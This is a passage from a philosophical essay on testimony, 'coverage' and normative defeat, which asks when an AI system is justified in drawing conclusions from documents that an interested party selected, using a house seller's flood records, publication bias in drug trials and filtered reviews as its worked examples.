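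Hume's, Reid's and Lackey's views mostly concern whether to accept a statement as true. In the house example, the surveyor was competent and the neighbours were honest. The assistant could have met all three standards for every sentence in the six documents. But the claim that the cellar never floods was not in any of the documents. The assistant inferred it, and that inference needed a further premise, that any flood would have shown up in the documents.

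Robert Audi notes that a testifier has to select what to attend to, and can "in a certain way, mislead" by doing so. According to the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something gives her a guarantee that helps justify her belief. A speaker can't give this guarantee by accident, so the seller who uploaded six files guaranteed nothing about a seventh. If the assistant had asked him whether these were all the records of water in the cellar, a "yes" would have been a lie, and many people are less comfortable lying than leaving things out.

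### Whether the system would have heard

Goldberg has studied the missing premise under the name "coverage". People sometimes reject a claim because they think they would have heard about it by now if it were true. In an article for the Illinois Times, he calls this the "no news shortcut". Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely assume that it is still standing. But extreme world poverty fell sharply over two decades with hardly any news coverage, and a friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that it had fallen.

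A person can infer from a lack of reports that something isn't happening only if it would be easy to observe, competent reporters would find it and manage to publish it, and their reports would reach her. A reader who still expects full local coverage after most of her town's newspapers have closed may think that conditions in the local prison are fine because nobody has reported otherwise.

Some arithmetic shows how much silence is worth. Let c be the chance that the hearer would have learned of a flood if there had been one. If nobody reports floods that didn't happen, then:

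P(flood | silence) = P(flood) × (1 − c) / [P(flood) × (1 − c) + P(no flood)]

Suppose the house assistant starts with a 20% chance that the cellar has flooded. If it did flood, there is a 90% chance each that somebody made a record, that the record still exists, and that it would reach the assistant. The product, c, is 73%, and silence lowers the chance of a flood from 20% to 6%. Now suppose the seller controls the last step and passes on only one damaging record in ten. Then c is 8%, and silence lowers the chance of a flood only to 19%. The assistant in the example reasoned as though it were in the first situation.

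*Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) extends the idea of coverage from missing news to unanswered objections. Hrishikesh Joshi argues that laypeople are justified in trusting experts only if the experts publicly answer even bad objections, because laypeople can't tell which ones are bad. Levy replies that people who can't judge objections can't judge the answers either, so public answers wouldn't help them. He thinks laypeople can instead rely on the thought that experts would have dealt with any good objection. This requires them to be justified in believing that experts would address a serious objection and change their minds if it succeeded, and that laypeople would hear about the change.

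That last condition fails for obscure matters. Levy's example is a video claiming that a volcano on Santorini erupted around 2500 BCE, rather than in the seventeenth century BCE as researchers had concluded. A viewer can't dismiss the claim just because she hasn't heard it elsewhere, since few news outlets would report a new date. This is a serious limit for AI systems, because people often ask them about such details.

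Levy also concedes that good and bad coverage can look the same to the person relying on it. Someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science may reason just like someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science. Coverage in his sense depends on how reliable the experts and the news are. This problem may be unavoidable for people, but developers have more control because they can test whether a search tool would have returned a known piece of counterevidence.

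### Evidence the system should have had

A hearer with poor coverage can look for more evidence. Many philosophers think that if she should have looked and didn't, the evidence she would have found can remove her justification. They call this normative defeat.

The usual example comes from Hilary Kornblith. A young physicist presents his favourite hypothesis at a conference and is so eager for praise that he doesn't listen when a colleague raises a devastating objection. The objection isn't part of his evidence, because he never took it in, but Kornblith still thinks the physicist's belief is unjustified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, the leading evidentialists, reply that the physicist has failed professionally or morally, but his belief can still fit the evidence he has.

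In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) sides with Kornblith, partly because habits like the physicist's also make a person's beliefs less reliable. He distinguishes evidence a person could get from evidence she should get. A letter about a friend's whereabouts may be evidence she should have read if it is lying on her own desk. If it is on a colleague's desk, she could read it but has no duty to, and if it is still at the post office, she can't read it.

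Goldberg bases the "should" on what other people may legitimately expect. Patients expect a pharmacist to know about a recall, so missing the notice doesn't excuse him. Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, sets out Goldberg's principle that a belief can be no more justified than the believer's actual evidence makes it, and no more justified than it would be if she had obtained the evidence she should have had and responded to it rationally.

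Benton thinks the principle is too strong. It implies that if an unread report has already lowered someone's justification, reading it should make no further difference, but surely bad news lowers justification more once a person has read it. Goldberg could say that the unread report lowers justification only partway, but he would then have to explain how far.

Expectations are also a weak basis for duties. A professor who always reviews papers within a week leads editors to expect it, but she breaks no rule if she once takes two weeks. We still need to explain which expectations create duties and which only predict behaviour.

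Benton worries most about circularity. Philosophers wanted defeaters to help explain when someone knows something, but whether missing evidence defeats a belief can depend on whether the believer already knows the truth. Suppose you are sitting in a pub with Blake when a friend texts you that Blake is in the park, and you haven't opened the text. It can't undermine your belief that Blake is in the pub, because you can see him. If your only evidence were a note from Blake saying he was heading to the pub, the same unread text might well undermine your belief.

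This last objection does little to show that the house assistant's belief was justified, because the assistant had only the equivalent of the note. Madison raises a different kind of doubt in *On Social Defeat*, arguing that existing kinds of defeater can explain cases in which the social environment seems to destroy knowledge, so no special class is needed.

Graf proposes a rule that avoids penalising bad luck. A belief is undefeated if the believer has evidence that all the relevant evidence, including what she hasn't seen, supports it on balance, and she bases the belief partly on that evidence. A doctor who reads a blood test meets the rule if she also relies on what she knows about how accurate such tests are and how well she interprets them. If she checks carefully and still misses something, she remains justified. Someone who trusts a tabloid without checking it isn't justified, even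 if the columnist happens to be excellent.

Goldberg's ceiling and Graf's rule can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an assistant searched the council's flood records and asked the seller for his insurance history, but the seller sent a skilfully edited version. The assistant's belief may be justified under Graf's rule, but it isn't under Goldberg's ceiling if the couple could fairly expect the assistant to get the history directly from the insurer. Graf's rule seems fairer to the assistant, but its weakness is that a clever seller can also supply the evidence that nothing is missing.

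### Whether cheap search creates a stronger duty

In one of Graf's examples, a man believes that the tip of the tongue is mainly responsible for tasting sweetness. He learned this at school, seems to remember confirming it as a child, and looks it up again in his old biology book. A quick web search would have shown him that the belief is a well-known misconception. Graf thinks he is still justified, because he took reasonable care.

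Such leniency is harder to justify for an AI agent, because it can run the search in seconds and its users often delegate a question to it so that it will look things up. The man's check was also poor, since an old textbook is likely to repeat what he learned at school. An agent that rereads the seller's documents makes the same mistake.

But an agent isn't obliged to search just because it can. Graf explicitly allows for evidence that a person could have but isn't required to have. A single search takes little effort, but an agent could run a thousand on any question, and reading the results takes resources. The results may also be one-sided, so ten more searches of the same collection could make the agent more confident without making it better informed.

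A search is sensible when it is likely enough to change a decision that matters. Suppose the couple would save £20,000 by learning about a flood before they made an offer, and the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that a records search would reveal one. The search is then worth about £1,000, far more than it costs. If they had asked which month the survey took place, the answer would be in the document and a search would be worth nothing.

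An agent has a stronger duty to look for other sources when searching is easy, particularly if an interested party, such as a seller, supplied the documents and a mistake would be expensive. The duty ends when further searches are unlikely to find anything new. Developers decide whether to give an agent search tools. An agent without them can't have this duty, but it can still say that it has seen only what the seller sent.

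### The cases compared

The table applies these theories to six conclusions a system might draw from genuine or mostly genuine inputs. "Coverage" refers to whether counterevidence would have reached the system without a further search.

| Conclusion | Trust in the statements | Coverage | Duty to look further | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antidepressant works as well as the journals suggest | Reductionists can cite the journals' record. Non-reductionists allow trust until the reader learns of publication bias. | Poor. Most failed trials never reached a journal. | Yes, for a system reviewing the drug, because the FDA publishes its reviews. | Unjustified about the size of the effect. A more cautious belief that the drug beats placebo can allow for some missing trials. |
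| Pneumonia patients with asthma can safely go home | Either view permits trust in the entries, which hospital staff recorded correctly. | Poor. Most asthma patients got intensive care, and the data omit treatment. | Yes, by asking doctors. Rereading the data wouldn't help. | Unjustified. The data support a claim about patients who got the usual care, not about patients sent home. |
| A video shows a fire in Tel Aviv | Reductionists would want a reason to trust the account. Non-reductionists can treat the common mislabelling of war footage as a defeater. | Uncertain. The BBC used matching footage from Glasgow, but Grok had to find it. | Yes. Users had asked Grok about the video. | Unjustified. The caption was false, and Grok had good reason to check it. |
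| A rumour about a news event is true | Reductionists find little reason to trust unknown accounts. Non-reductionists may accept each post, but the posts don't establish the rumour. | Poor. The people testing the models controlled the feed. | None, because the models couldn't search. | Unjustified. The models should have withheld judgement. |
| The evidence favours banning cars from the high street | Either view can permit trust in the campaign's true articles. | Poor. Those articles filled all five places. | Yes. The objections were in the same collection. | Unjustified as a summary of the evidence, even if the ban is a good idea. |
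| The winning debater's answer is correct | The software's check supports trust in the quotations. The debaters' motives are a reason to doubt their arguments. | Fairly good if a skilled opponent had a reason to quote the missing passage. | Yes, if the judge can read the text. | Often justified for a judge who can't read it, but less so if the opponent is weak. |

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree most about the anonymous posts, but even there the disagreement barely changes the verdict. Coverage matters more in most rows. The Glasgow video is an exception because its caption was false, and theories of testimony are best suited to false statements.

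Some verdicts are open to challenge. An evidentialist could call a system justified in believing the journals if it had seen no sign of publication bias. Goldberg and Graf might disagree about a reviewer who carefully searched the public registry for vilazodone trials and found only the published ones. Graf could call the reviewer's belief justified, whereas Goldberg would ask whether people expect a drug reviewer to read the FDA's files.

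### If selection is always possible

A sceptic might say that these standards rule out too many beliefs. Somebody could have chosen the documents in any set selectively, including the ones that revealed the missing drug trials. If that possibility removes justification, no belief based on documents is justified, including the sceptic's belief that selection is common.

The mere possibility of selection isn't a defeater, though. Graf assumes that a defeater must itself have some support, which seems right. A traveller has much more reason to doubt a timetable if a guard tells her it is out of date than if she only reflects that timetables sometimes are.

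The size of the doubt matters too, and a small doubt about how evidence was selected can leave it almost as strong. Suppose a good hotel gets positive reviews from 90% of its guests and a bad one from 30%. A traveller who thinks the hotel is equally likely to be good or bad reads one positive review. If someone picked the review at random, it triples the odds that the hotel is good, raising the probability to 75%. If the hotel picked it and could always find a positive one, the probability stays at 50%. If there is a 5% chance that the hotel picked it, and it was otherwise picked at random, the probability is 73%.

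The sceptic is right, however, that more documents from one supplier can't make the traveller nearly certain. Suppose she reads ten positive reviews on the same page, and there is still a 5% chance that the hotel picked them all. If the reviews were certain to be a random sample, they would multiply the odds that the hotel is good by about 59,000. With the 5% suspicion, they multiply the odds by less than 8, which gives an 88% probability that it is good. However many reviews she reads on that page, the odds can't rise above 20 to 1, because a bad hotel that picks its own reviews would look just as good. Documents from a different supplier might make her nearly certain.

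Yudkowsky explains in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* why a speaker's selection of evidence does not justify dismissing every unwelcome argument. Someone annoyed by an argument usually knows the dispute already, including the best points on her own side. She therefore has no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding further points in her favour, and should still weigh the argument on its merits. Someone new to a question who has heard only one side should be much more careful.

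A language model can be in either position. It has probably read the main arguments about banning cars many times, so a campaign article that omits the shopkeepers' worries won't necessarily mislead it. Nor should it dismiss the article's figures on road deaths just because a campaigner chose them. But it has read nothing about this cellar, so it has no way of knowing the facts the seller leaves out.

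A model should also discount evidence for possible selection equally on both sides. Loi argues that systems should scrutinise sources equally, whatever position they support, and should judge a source separately from its argument. Otherwise a model could appear careful while calling one side's evidence cherry-picked and accepting the other side's at face value.

### What this would require of a working system

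To be justified in relying on a source, an AI system needs to know something about how the documents were selected, though it rarely needs to know the exact rule. A label naming each document's supplier provides some of this information. If the supplier is a person, the system can also ask what they left out.

Before relying on a search that found no counterevidence, the system should also consider whether the search would probably have found some if the conclusion were false. Searching for the address and the words "dry cellar" fails this test. Searching a council's records of river floods might pass it for a house by a river, but those records probably wouldn't mention groundwater that seeps in every February. An insurance history would be better, if it comes from the insurer.

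Finally, its confidence should reflect both. If the house assistant had only the seller's files, it should have stayed close to its original 20% estimate of a flood. A clean history from the insurer would justify a much lower figure. If the seller refused to let the insurer release the history, the assistant should probably raise its estimate, tell the couple why, and advise them not to offer the full price yet.
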